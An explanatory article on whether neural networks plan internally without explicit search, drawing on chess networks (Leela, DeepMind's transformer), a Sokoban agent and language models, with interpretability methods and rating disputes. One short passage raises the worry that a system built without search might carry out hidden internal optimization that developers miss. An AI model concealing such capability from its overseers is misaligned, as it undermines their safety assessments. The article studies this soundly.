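# Learned look-ahead inside neural networks that run no explicit search

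## What it means for a network to plan without a search program

A trained neural network uses learned look-ahead when it represents a future step internally and uses that representation to choose its present one. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples or by trial and error. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. Some networks play strong chess, solve box-pushing puzzles or complete rhyming couplets without a separate planning program. Researchers disagree about whether these networks plan internally or rely on a very large stock of memorized cases and rules of thumb. Much of the evidence comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, chose the game partly because people know how to write chess engines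 by hand, and so know what reasoning to look for.

### A small search tree

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their work with a position in which White has only one winning move. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White controls the escape square g8 and has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. White moves the knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and the rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. In the interpretability literature, a "move" is one turn by one player (chess players would say half-move), so this line is three moves long. The *principal variation* of a position is the best line of play for both sides from that position.

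A chess engine finds the knight move by *explicit search*: a program outside any network generates possible future positions one by one and evaluates them. An average position has about 30 legal moves, so a full tree three moves deep holds roughly 27,000 sequences. The program scores the positions at the ends of the branches and carries the scores back, taking the highest score wherever White chooses and the lowest wherever Black does. For a first move *a*, a reply *b* and a follow-up *c*, that gives

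value(*a*) = min over *b* of [ max over *c* of score(*a*, *b*, *c*) ].

Suppose mate scores 100, a lost knight −3 and no change 0. After the knight check and Black's capture, most moves leave White at −3, but rook to h4 scores 100, so the position is worth 100 to White. The capture was Black's only reply, so the knight move is also worth 100. Playing the rook to h4 immediately scores about 0, because the pawn on h7 still shields the king, so the program plays the knight move.

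Real engines search only part of the tree. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the branches that neural networks rate as promising. A *policy network* gives a probability to each possible move, and a *value network* estimates how well the position will turn out. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without the search, and "Leela" below means that network alone.

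### Four other ways to find the knight move

A chess network that plays well in positions absent from its training set is doing more than retrieving stored moves. A lookup table stores positions together with the move to play in each. If it holds this exact position, it returns knight to g6, but nothing in the mechanism corresponds to a rook, a file or a mate. If one irrelevant pawn on the far side of the board is shifted, the table has no entry for the new position. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on positions from 10 million games and point out that virtually every new game still reaches positions absent from the training set.

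A heuristic, by contrast, responds to features of the present board, so the stray pawn makes no difference. A crude heuristic might favour any knight check next to a cornered king. A *multi-move pattern* is a richer heuristic, a memorized arrangement of pieces that the network associates with a good sequence of moves without working the sequence out. A commenter on Jenner's online post about the paper described how a network might acquire one for this position. Training first makes knight to g6 likely whenever the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Training then adds exceptions for cases where the move fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. With enough exceptions, the pattern is nearly always right.

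*Look-ahead* requires that the network represent at least one future step, such as the rook's arrival on h4, and that this representation affect its current choice. A single line of future steps is enough, so the network does not need to consider any other first move.

Look-ahead is hard to tell apart from a multi-move pattern because both need information about h4, so erasing what the network stores about that square would damage both. The commenter argued that they would differ on unfamiliar combinations. If no training game contained a bishop dropping back to block this kind of mate, a network relying on the pattern would still recommend knight to g6 with the bishop on d2, while a network that follows the line through would find the bishop's block on h6 and reject the move. Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network might handle the blocked mate only for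 a rook on h4, for rooks anywhere on the h-file, for every rook mate, or for bishop mates and trapped queens as well, and it isn't obvious at which of these stages pattern becomes look-ahead. Jenner seems right, so it is more useful to ask how wide a range of positions one mechanism serves.

*Internal search* is look-ahead that also compares several alternative lines. In the example, the network would follow the knight line and at least one rival, such as the immediate rook move, and prefer the better one. Jenner's post describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines: it might follow one promising line, find that it fails, and fall back on a safe-looking move by rule of thumb. A position with two separate routes to mate could distinguish these cases. If researchers block the network's representation of one route, a network that compares lines should still rate the position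 as won, and its rating should drop sharply only when they block both. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner reported seeing roughly this in a few hand-made puzzles, but the team never tested it systematically, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Look-ahead, as defined above, does not require this evaluation. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, separately measure how far ahead a language model's computation reaches and whether the model keeps track of alternative continuations. This is close to the distinction between look-ahead and internal search.

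### Paying for planning in advance

The usual name for what such networks do is *amortized planning*, a term that appears in the title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper. It means doing the computation for planning during training, so that the trained network gives a planner's answer in one or a few forward passes. Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts it with direct optimization, in which a program works out the best response afresh for each new situation, as tree search does. An amortized system instead fits a function that maps problems to solutions, using a collection of solved problems. Building the collection takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the average computation per answer falls as the system answers more problems.

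Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to evaluate 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a legal move. At 50 milliseconds each, this comes to about 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. They then trained a network to predict those evaluations. To choose a move, the trained network runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without generating any later positions.

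Millidge notes that a tree search given more time can go deeper and find play unlike anything it produced before, while an amortized system is limited by how well its learned function generalizes to new inputs. The term "amortization" does not specify how a network computes its answers. A network trained on a planner's outputs could reproduce them through multi-move patterns, look-ahead, internal search or some mixture of these.

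Discussions of planning without search often conflate two kinds of training. In one, a network learns to match the results of a search. Ruoss and colleagues trained DeepMind's chess networks this way, and the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the output of tree searches that an earlier model had run. The training data did not include the search trees themselves, but every target came from a tree search.

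Other networks train with no search anywhere. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards for its own attempts, and its designers gave it neither a planner nor an explicit model of how the puzzle responds to actions. Language models are in a similar position, since their basic training consists of predicting the next word or word fragment in existing text. (People who plan wrote much of that text, so the separation is less clean than in Sokoban.)

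Neither kind of network runs a search program when it acts. Look-ahead inside Leela would show that a network can learn part of a planner's method from the planner's answers alone, whereas finding it inside the Sokoban agent would show that planning can arise with no planner to imitate. The Sokoban result is more surprising, and more relevant to systems that learn mainly from reward.

### Looking inside a transformer

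Leela, DeepMind's chess networks and current language models are all transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, or tokens. In a language model the tokens are words or word fragments; in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which passes up through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds something to the list and hands it on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer's work as a sum:

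new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens. A head at one position assigns weights to other positions, reads from them in proportion to those weights, and writes the result into its own position's stream. Leela has 15 layers with 24 heads each. Because each token represents one square, researchers can examine, for example, what the network stores at h4 and which heads carry that information to g6.

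A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some fact off these internal states, such as the square where the move after next will land. If it succeeds on positions outside its training set, the fact was recoverable from the state. But the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. To check for this, Jenner and colleagues trained the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and measured how much worse it did. As Zhang and colleagues write, "Decodability is not causality," and even a clean result doesn't show that the network uses the fact.

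To find out whether the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. *Activation patching* replaces part of the internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. They then run the Colosseum sentence again, overwriting one component with its saved value from the Louvre run. The two sentences differ only in the landmark, so if the answer moves toward "Paris", that component carried information about the landmark. For chess, Jenner and colleagues paired each puzzle with a copy altered so that a different move became best, for example by adding or removing a piece.

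*Ablation* is a blunter method that sets a component or connection to zero. The result shows whether the component mattered for anything, including things unrelated to the question, such as which language a sentence is in. *Steering* adds a chosen direction to the internal state to push behaviour a particular way. Researchers usually obtain this direction by taking the difference between the model's states under two contrasting conditions, according to *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how language models process positive and negative sentiment.

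Interventions can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kinds of input it was tested on. Copying a spoiled state into a good run shows which parts were necessary for the right answer, while copying a good state into a spoiled run shows which parts were sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can produce the right answer alone, spoiling one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Some networks contain backup heads that take over part of the work when another head fails.

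In all such experiments, a probe shows that information is present in the network, and an intervention shows whether the network uses it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, call these encoding evidence and causal evidence, and they found that the first can occur without the second. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 language models they tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break, but replacing that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme had almost no effect on what the model wrote. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) sets a stricter condition for language models by also requiring that the representation of a future word cause the model to write the words that lead up to it.

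Chess researchers often report the size of an intervention's effect in *log odds*. If the network gives the right move probability *p*, the log odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In one of their patching experiments, Jenner and colleagues measured an average drop of 1.88, which would take a move from 50% (log odds of 0) to 13%, since 1/(1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13. The same drop would take a move from 90% to 58%, so the change in probability depends on the starting point.

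### Systems meant not to reason from consequences

Several proposals for safer AI try to avoid *consequentialist reasoning*, which means choosing actions by predicting and ranking their outcomes. One is the approval-directed agent, which takes whatever action its overseer would rate highest. A designer can leave all search programs out of such a system and still train it on judgments that required foresight. Millidge raised the possibility that, for some problems, an amortized network might best match its targets by carrying out a direct optimization internally, in which case its developers would overestimate its safety. Millidge thought this would be difficult for existing designs, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no built-in way to branch, but expected that the assessment might change as networks grow and their architectures improve.

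## Evidence from playing strength: grandmaster-level chess without search

The easiest evidence to collect about planning without a search program is how well a network plays. Ruoss and colleagues reported that their network reached the level of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, in fast online games. Chess strength is measured with Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how many of the points in a game each can expect. Equal players expect half the points, while a player rated 400 below the opponent expects about 9%. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts weak players at roughly 500 and the strongest humans at 3000. Ratings vary between pools of players, however, and this variation caused most of the argument over the grandmaster claim.

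### From Stockfish's evaluations to a move

The Stockfish evaluations described in the previous section form a dataset called ChessBench. Its games, which people played on the website Lichess in February 2023, contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted each score *c* into a winning chance:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 *c*)).

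A one-pawn lead converts to a win percentage of 59%, and a three-pawn lead to 75%. Every forced mate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

The researchers then cut the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin, much as an image classifier picks a category. Their largest network is a transformer with 270 million adjustable numbers in 16 layers. It receives a text description of the present board and one candidate move, with almost nothing about how the game got there, and it returns a probability for each bin. If *p_k*(*s*, *a*) is the probability of bin *k* for move *a* in position *s*, and *z_k* is the winning chance at the middle of that bin, the expected value of the move is

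*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_k *p_k*(*s*, *a*) · *z_k*,

and the program plays the legal move with the highest *Q*.

This example uses invented probabilities for two candidate moves in the mating position from the previous section. For knight to g6, the network puts 90% on the top bin, whose middle is 99.6, and 10% on a bin at 50.4. The expected value is 0.9 × 99.6 + 0.1 × 50.4 = 94.7. For the immediate rook to h4, it puts 80% on the bin at 50.4 and 20% on one at 69.9, which gives 54.3, so the program plays the knight move. The arithmetic is the same whether the network represented the rook's later arrival on h4 or recognized a pattern that usually wins.

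This procedure takes about 30 forward passes per move. Whether it counts as "searchless" depends on the variant. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a state-value network, which rates a position without taking a move as input. To use it, a program plays each legal move, has the network rate the resulting position from the opponent's side, and picks the move with the lowest rating for the opponent. This is explicit search one move deep, since a program outside the network generates each next position. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a paper on chess networks that learn to predict future positions, classes both variants as depth-one search. That seems slightly too strong for the main variant, because nothing outside the network computes the position after each move. But the outside program does compare the candidate moves, so good play by this system is not evidence that the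 network compares first moves internally.

A third variant, *behavioural cloning*, avoids the problem because the network learns to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, in a single pass. It was also the weakest of the three. When the researchers trained small networks on the same million games, the action-value version solved 83.3% of test puzzles, the state-value version 77.5% and the cloned version 65.7%. Part of the reason is that the cloned version had less training data than the action-value version, since each position supplies about 30 action values but only one best move. With 40 million training examples each, the two value-based versions played equally well, and the cloned one was still about 250 Elo points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this is because the best-move label does not record how good the other moves were.

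### How strong it was

The researchers ran a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. They also tested each player on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a solution only if every move was correct. They entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in three forms: the policy network alone, the value network applied to each legal move, and the full engine with 400 simulations per move. Each simulation is one trip down the search tree.

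| Player | Multi-move search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 270M | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
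| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer beat both of AlphaZero's networks and roughly tied with Leela's policy network, but Leela's value network was stronger. It finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9%. Ruoss and colleagues say that they did not close this gap and do not know whether larger networks would. They also warn against relying too heavily on comparisons between engines, since the others were trained differently and had access to the game's history.

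Search greatly strengthened every network that was tested both with and without it. It added 440 rating points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network rated 1,658 by its policy alone reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 of those points. A forward pass in these networks therefore falls far short of replacing a deep tree search.

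If a transformer does look ahead, it has to do so across its layers, so the number of layers may matter. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks with different depths, adjusting their width to keep the total size equal. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. They report that improvement levels off at around sixteen layers, and note that a transformer might unroll a step-by-step computation across its depth. They do not explain the drop at four layers, which also appears in how often the network picked Stockfish's best move (44.3%, against 51.5% with two layers). That training run probably went badly, but the paper gives only one figure per depth, which is not enough to confirm this. Without the four-layer result, the trend fits look-ahead and pattern recognition equally well, because complicated patterns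 also take several layers to assemble from simple ones.

### The argument against memorization

Ruoss and colleagues argue that their results rule out memorization. The training set contains 14.7% of the positions in their test games, mostly opening positions that many games share, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. A lookup table built from the training set would therefore contain the starting positions of about 133 puzzles, while the network solved about 9,540.

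Another experiment suggests that variety in the training positions helped the network far more than repetition. The researchers had removed duplicate positions from the training data, so the network saw common openings only a handful of times. When they trained a small network on positions in their natural proportions, with popular openings repeated as often as people play them, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

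This rules out a lookup table, but the network could still solve thousands of new puzzles using learned multi-move patterns. Even on a new board, the five or six pieces that matter may be in an arrangement that appeared in the training data.

The researchers also tested the 9-million-parameter network at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back rows are shuffled at the start, so opening knowledge is of little use. The network had a rating of 2054 at ordinary chess on Lichess, but only 1539 against bots at Fischer random chess. The 515-point drop suggests that much of its skill depended on the kinds of position that ordinary games produce. This is what one would expect from learned patterns, but it isn't decisive, because a network that looked ahead and then misjudged the unfamiliar positions at the end of each line would also get worse. The researchers did not report the same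 test for the largest network.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The headline rating of 2895 comes from 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess. The same network was rated 2299 against opponents that were almost all bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of nearly 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Few humans on Lichess play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

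The first of these reasons is that every forced mate falls into the top bin, so the network has no basis for choosing a quick mate over a slow one. In one game a smaller version played for a mate in five when it had a mate in three, and such a network can switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish. If the network gave its top five moves winning chances above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. They added a separate rule for draws by repetition, which the network could not detect because its input did not include earlier positions. A search engine was therefore involved in some of the games, but only after the network had reached an overwhelming position.

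A critic writing in *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* thought these repairs mattered little and objected instead to the network's opponents. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings, perhaps more at the top. Lichess also does not pair bots with people automatically, so the people who played this bot had sought it out, and nobody knows how they compare with other players. The researchers recruited strong players to comment on the network's games but did not report a match against them.

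One of the researchers replied in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of its 365 games against humans, some of whom held international titles. The critic accepted this and added a correction to the post. A frequent Lichess player also wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800 on the site, which would put the network's 2895 above most of them.

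So the claim is probably right for blitz. A better objection, from another commenter, is that the network plays no better with more time to think, whereas a human does. In a game lasting several hours, the grandmaster could calculate, but the network would still make its one set of passes. For this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, noting that no one has tested a network of this kind at classical time controls.

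The choice of opponents can change a rating by hundreds of points, even when all of them are programs. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess transformer that follows instructions on playing style, gives DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network a rating of 2403 from games against Stockfish, compared with a rating of 2025 in the original tournament. Comparisons between searchless networks therefore mean little unless their ratings come from the same pool of opponents.

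### Stronger networks since 2024

The developers of Leela Chess Zero objected that DeepMind's transformer was not the strongest network of its type. In February 2024, their *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* described tests on 1,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings between 2200 and 2800. The project's newest networks solved clearly more of them than DeepMind had reported for its own network. The project's BT4 network did so even when it chose its move in a single pass, while DeepMind's evaluated every legal move in turn. These tests used only puzzles, but results from games soon followed.

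*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports 1,000 games between each of its networks and DeepMind's. On a scale that sets DeepMind's transformer at 2299, the paper's largest network was rated 2347 using a single pass per move and about a thirtieth of the computation. By 2026, Monroe and colleagues had raised the single-pass rating to 2374 and reached 2466 with a version that evaluates the position after every legal move. The single-pass version uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 427 billion for DeepMind's.

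This network, Leela-CF, has 15 layers, one fewer than DeepMind's, so a longer chain of internal steps cannot explain its advantage. Monroe and colleagues credit a design that lets the network relate squares according to how pieces move, instead of treating the board as a line of text. Its training data also differed. The games came from an earlier network that searched 600 positions per move, and the targets recorded how much of the search went to each move. Ruoss and colleagues had suspected that richer targets of this kind would overcome the weakness of single-pass play. Leela-CF's single-pass version is only 92 points behind its value version, which is consistent with their suspicion, but nobody has isolated the effect of the targets from the other factors.

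Miłosz and colleagues started from the released BT4 network, which they identify with Leela-CF, and trained it further through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, their best version had gained 17 ± 8 points, reaching about 2391. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. On this scale, 2391 appears to be the highest published rating for a network that uses one pass per move, and 2466 the highest for one that rates every legal move. *CHSM8* lists searchless networks as high as 2580, but those ratings come from games against Stockfish, which produce higher numbers.

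Engines that search are still much stronger than networks that play without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a computer rating list from April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. The list uses its own scale, so subtracting a rating on another scale from these would be meaningless.

### Why strength does not identify the algorithm

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation "can indeed be distilled into large transformers". Their evidence supports this in the sense that the network's outputs come close to Stockfish's on positions that were not in its training data. It does not support the stronger claim that the network follows anything like Stockfish's steps, since two systems can agree on nearly every move while working very differently inside.

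One might hope to learn more from how performance changes with the length of the required line. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on forced mates, and it had to choose correctly at every turn:

| Forced mate in | Solved in single passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, and their first moves are also harder to find. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. A network with limited look-ahead would show this pattern, but so would one with no look-ahead, because long combinations are more varied and each one appears less often in training.

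Errors are equally hard to interpret. The masters who reviewed the games of DeepMind's transformer said that in most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened the queen's line to it, and then took the bishop. A search three moves deep would have found this. The blunder suggests that the network doesn't reliably check its opponent's replies, but it could still check them in most positions.

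The two standard measures of strength, puzzle accuracy and performance in games, can move in opposite directions. As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. Its accuracy on the test puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in their study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. They attribute the fall to a mismatch between the puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. A high puzzle score therefore doesn't guarantee strong play, and neither score measures how far a network looks ahead.

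Researchers have mostly run their experiments on internal states on a fairly strong network. The Leela entry in DeepMind's tournament was a network called T82. Ruoss and colleagues described it as convolutional, an older design, but Miłosz and colleagues describe the T82 that interpretability researchers study as a transformer with the same width and number of layers. If the two are the same, Jenner and colleagues examined a network that plays at about 2292 on DeepMind's tournament scale, with one pass per move.

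## Evidence from interventions inside Leela's policy network

Leela's playing strength doesn't show what algorithm it uses, so Jenner and colleagues altered its internal state partway through a forward pass and measured how its choice of move changed. They found that, in hard tactical puzzles, the choice of the first move often depends on information stored at the square where a piece will land two moves later. In the position from the first section, White checks with the knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and the rook mates on h4. The landing square here is h4, which is empty when Leela chooses the first move.

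### How Leela turns a board into a move

Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and 109 million parameters. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later repeated the experiments on the same network. They also entered the network in a tournament, where it was rated 2268, while DeepMind's Leela entry kept its old rating of 2292. The two entries are probably the same network or closely related ones.

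The tree searches that Leela learned from visit promising moves more often than poor ones. If a search visits move *a* a total of *N*(*a*) times, the training target for that move is

target(*a*) = *N*(*a*) / Σ_b *N*(*b*).

For example, if a search spends 450 of its 500 visits on the knight check, that move's target is 90%. The target covers only the moves available now, so it excludes the rook's later move to h4. Leela's network also learns to predict who will win. If it represents the rook move before the knight has moved, it must be because doing so helps it predict either the search's visits or the winner.

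Each of the 64 squares enters the network with a description of the piece on it and a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move. Leela therefore gets some of the geometry of chess for free. At the other end, the network scores a move from square *i* to square *j* as

score(*i* → *j*) = *s_i* · *t_j*,

where *s_i* is a list of numbers computed from the final state of square *i*, and *t_j* is a list computed from the final state of square *j*. A final step removes illegal moves and turns the scores into probabilities.

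The score for the knight check therefore depends only on the final states of the knight's current square and g6. Information about h4 can affect that score only if attention heads move it to one of those two squares. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the network would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, which gave them specific squares to intervene on.

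The original Leela takes in the seven previous positions as well as the current one, but an artificially altered board has no history. Jenner and colleagues tried feeding it zeros, repeats of the current board and invented histories. This usually made little difference, but occasionally the output changed a lot for reasons they could not identify. Before their experiments, they therefore trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without a history, and found that it played as well as before. Sandmann and colleagues used the original network with real game histories in their own experiments and found the same patterns, so the extra training did not create them.

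### Using a weaker network to choose the puzzles

The experiments use puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each puzzle, only one move keeps the advantage, and the principal variation is at least three moves long. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500.

They did most of this filtering with a second chess network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, since a simple heuristic might then find that move. They also required Leela to give at least 50% to each of those moves, because they needed to know which line to look for inside it. Finally, the small network had to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent had two good replies, the solver's next move would depend on which one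 the opponent chose, and there would be no single future move to look for. In the example, the knight check and the rook's mating move are therefore hard to find, while the pawn's capture is easy.

According to Jenner's post about the project, the team began with a broader set of puzzles and got noisy results, often with small effects. Discarding the puzzles that the weak network could solve immediately made the results cleaner. According to the paper, the team chose its thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on interpretability results. Both accounts can be true, but the team seems to have decided to filter after some disappointing early experiments. This doesn't invalidate the results, because the filter uses only the two networks' outputs, not their internal mechanisms. But the effect sizes apply to positions in which Leela clearly outperforms a weak network. In the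 comments under the post, Jenner added that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as when Black's pawn takes the knight on g6. Most of the effects described below are weaker in the other 17% of these puzzles, and one reverses.

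Jenner and colleagues used the weak network a second time to produce the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. It kept a board only if the change cut Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% but barely affected the weak network, whose log odds for that move could fall by at most 0.2 (from a probability of 10% to about 8%, for example). It also rejected boards where the change made the position much better for the player to move, for example by leaving a queen open to capture, because the best move then changes for an uninteresting reason. From the remaining boards, it chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities least overall.

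In the example, the altered board has a pawn on h6, between h4 and Black's king on h8. The pawn blocks the rook's check, so the knight sacrifice no longer works. The knight can still give check on g6 and Black can still capture it with a pawn, so a network that simply favours knight checks against a cornered king would still rate the move highly. Patching with such boards picks out the parts of Leela that explain why it does better than the weak network. When the team patched with random positions from the dataset instead, many parts of the network seemed important, so the results did little to isolate specific ones.

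### The square where the rook will land

For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues patched states from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. They made 960 of these interventions per puzzle and recorded how far each one lowered the log odds of the correct move.

In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 has the largest effect in the late layers. Square h6 matters early because the two boards differ only there, so at the start no other square holds any information about the change. Square g6 matters late because the output stage reads the score for the knight move partly from it. The architecture gives no comparable reason for h4 to matter, and the square is empty on both boards.

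The same sequence appears in the averages over the whole dataset. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. The comparison is demanding because choosing the largest of 61 effects in every puzzle pushes the average up.

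The effect also varies a lot around the average. In Filan's interview, Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect, even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, but Jenner conceded that such explanations should perhaps not convince readers. Where there is an effect, it is often large, lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

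These results suggest that Leela's preference for the knight check depends on information stored at h4 about whether a rook there would be useful. They do not identify that information, which might represent the rook arriving and giving mate, or only a fact about the present board that a multi-move pattern would also use, such as a clear path from h4 to the king once the pawn on h7 is gone.

The patching experiments show no clear role for the opponent's reply, although a tree search would work out Black's reply before judging White's next move. In most of the puzzles, the reply's effect can't be tested separately because it lands on the same square as the first move. In the rest, patching the reply's square has little effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their dataset may be too obvious to need much representation, or that losing track of the reply may not make the first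 move look worse. The example supports the second suggestion. Black's only legal answer to the knight check is to capture the knight, so without that capture the check would already be mate, and Leela would have even more reason to play it. A fall in the log odds of the correct move is therefore a poor test of whether the network represents replies. Jenner's post also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not study it systematically.

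### Heads that carry information between squares

Since h4 matters around layer 10 and g6 matters most in later layers, attention heads must carry the information from h4 to g6. Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the weight a head at square *i* gives to square *j*. With 64 squares, each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 such weights.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest attention weight was the one with which the first move's landing square attends to the third move's (*A*(g6, h4) in the example). The paper describes the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

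To test this, the researchers set that one weight to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, which would take its probability from 50% to 18% or less. Setting the head's 4,095 other weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights in total, yet removing this one can change its choice of move. The look-ahead hypothesis also predicts the position of that weight.

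But in almost 90% of the puzzles, the loss was below 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information in those cases, or the network may rely on something else. L12H12 also seems to be specialized. In the 17% of puzzles where the reply lands on a different square from the first move, the comparison reverses, and removing the 4,095 other weights does more damage than removing the single one. Jenner and colleagues suspect the head has a different function in these puzzles. They also cut the link between the third move's square and the reply's square, which had even less effect. The evidence for this route from h4 to g6 therefore comes mainly from sacrifices in which the opponent recaptures.

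The first version of the paper by Jenner and colleagues measured only the policy output. The published version repeats the interventions while measuring Leela's estimated chance of winning, with similar results. This shows that the information from h4 affects Leela's assessment of the position as well as its choice among moves. It is not strong independent confirmation of the policy results, because both outputs depend on the same 15 layers.

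Other heads seem to work in the opposite direction, from a future move to its consequences. The researchers looked at attention weights in random positions and found 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 that resemble bishop moves and 29 that resemble rook moves. They call these *piece-movement heads*. For a given square, a rook head reads mainly from the squares in the same row and column. If Leela represents a rook arriving on h4, these heads could help it compute what the rook would attack from there.

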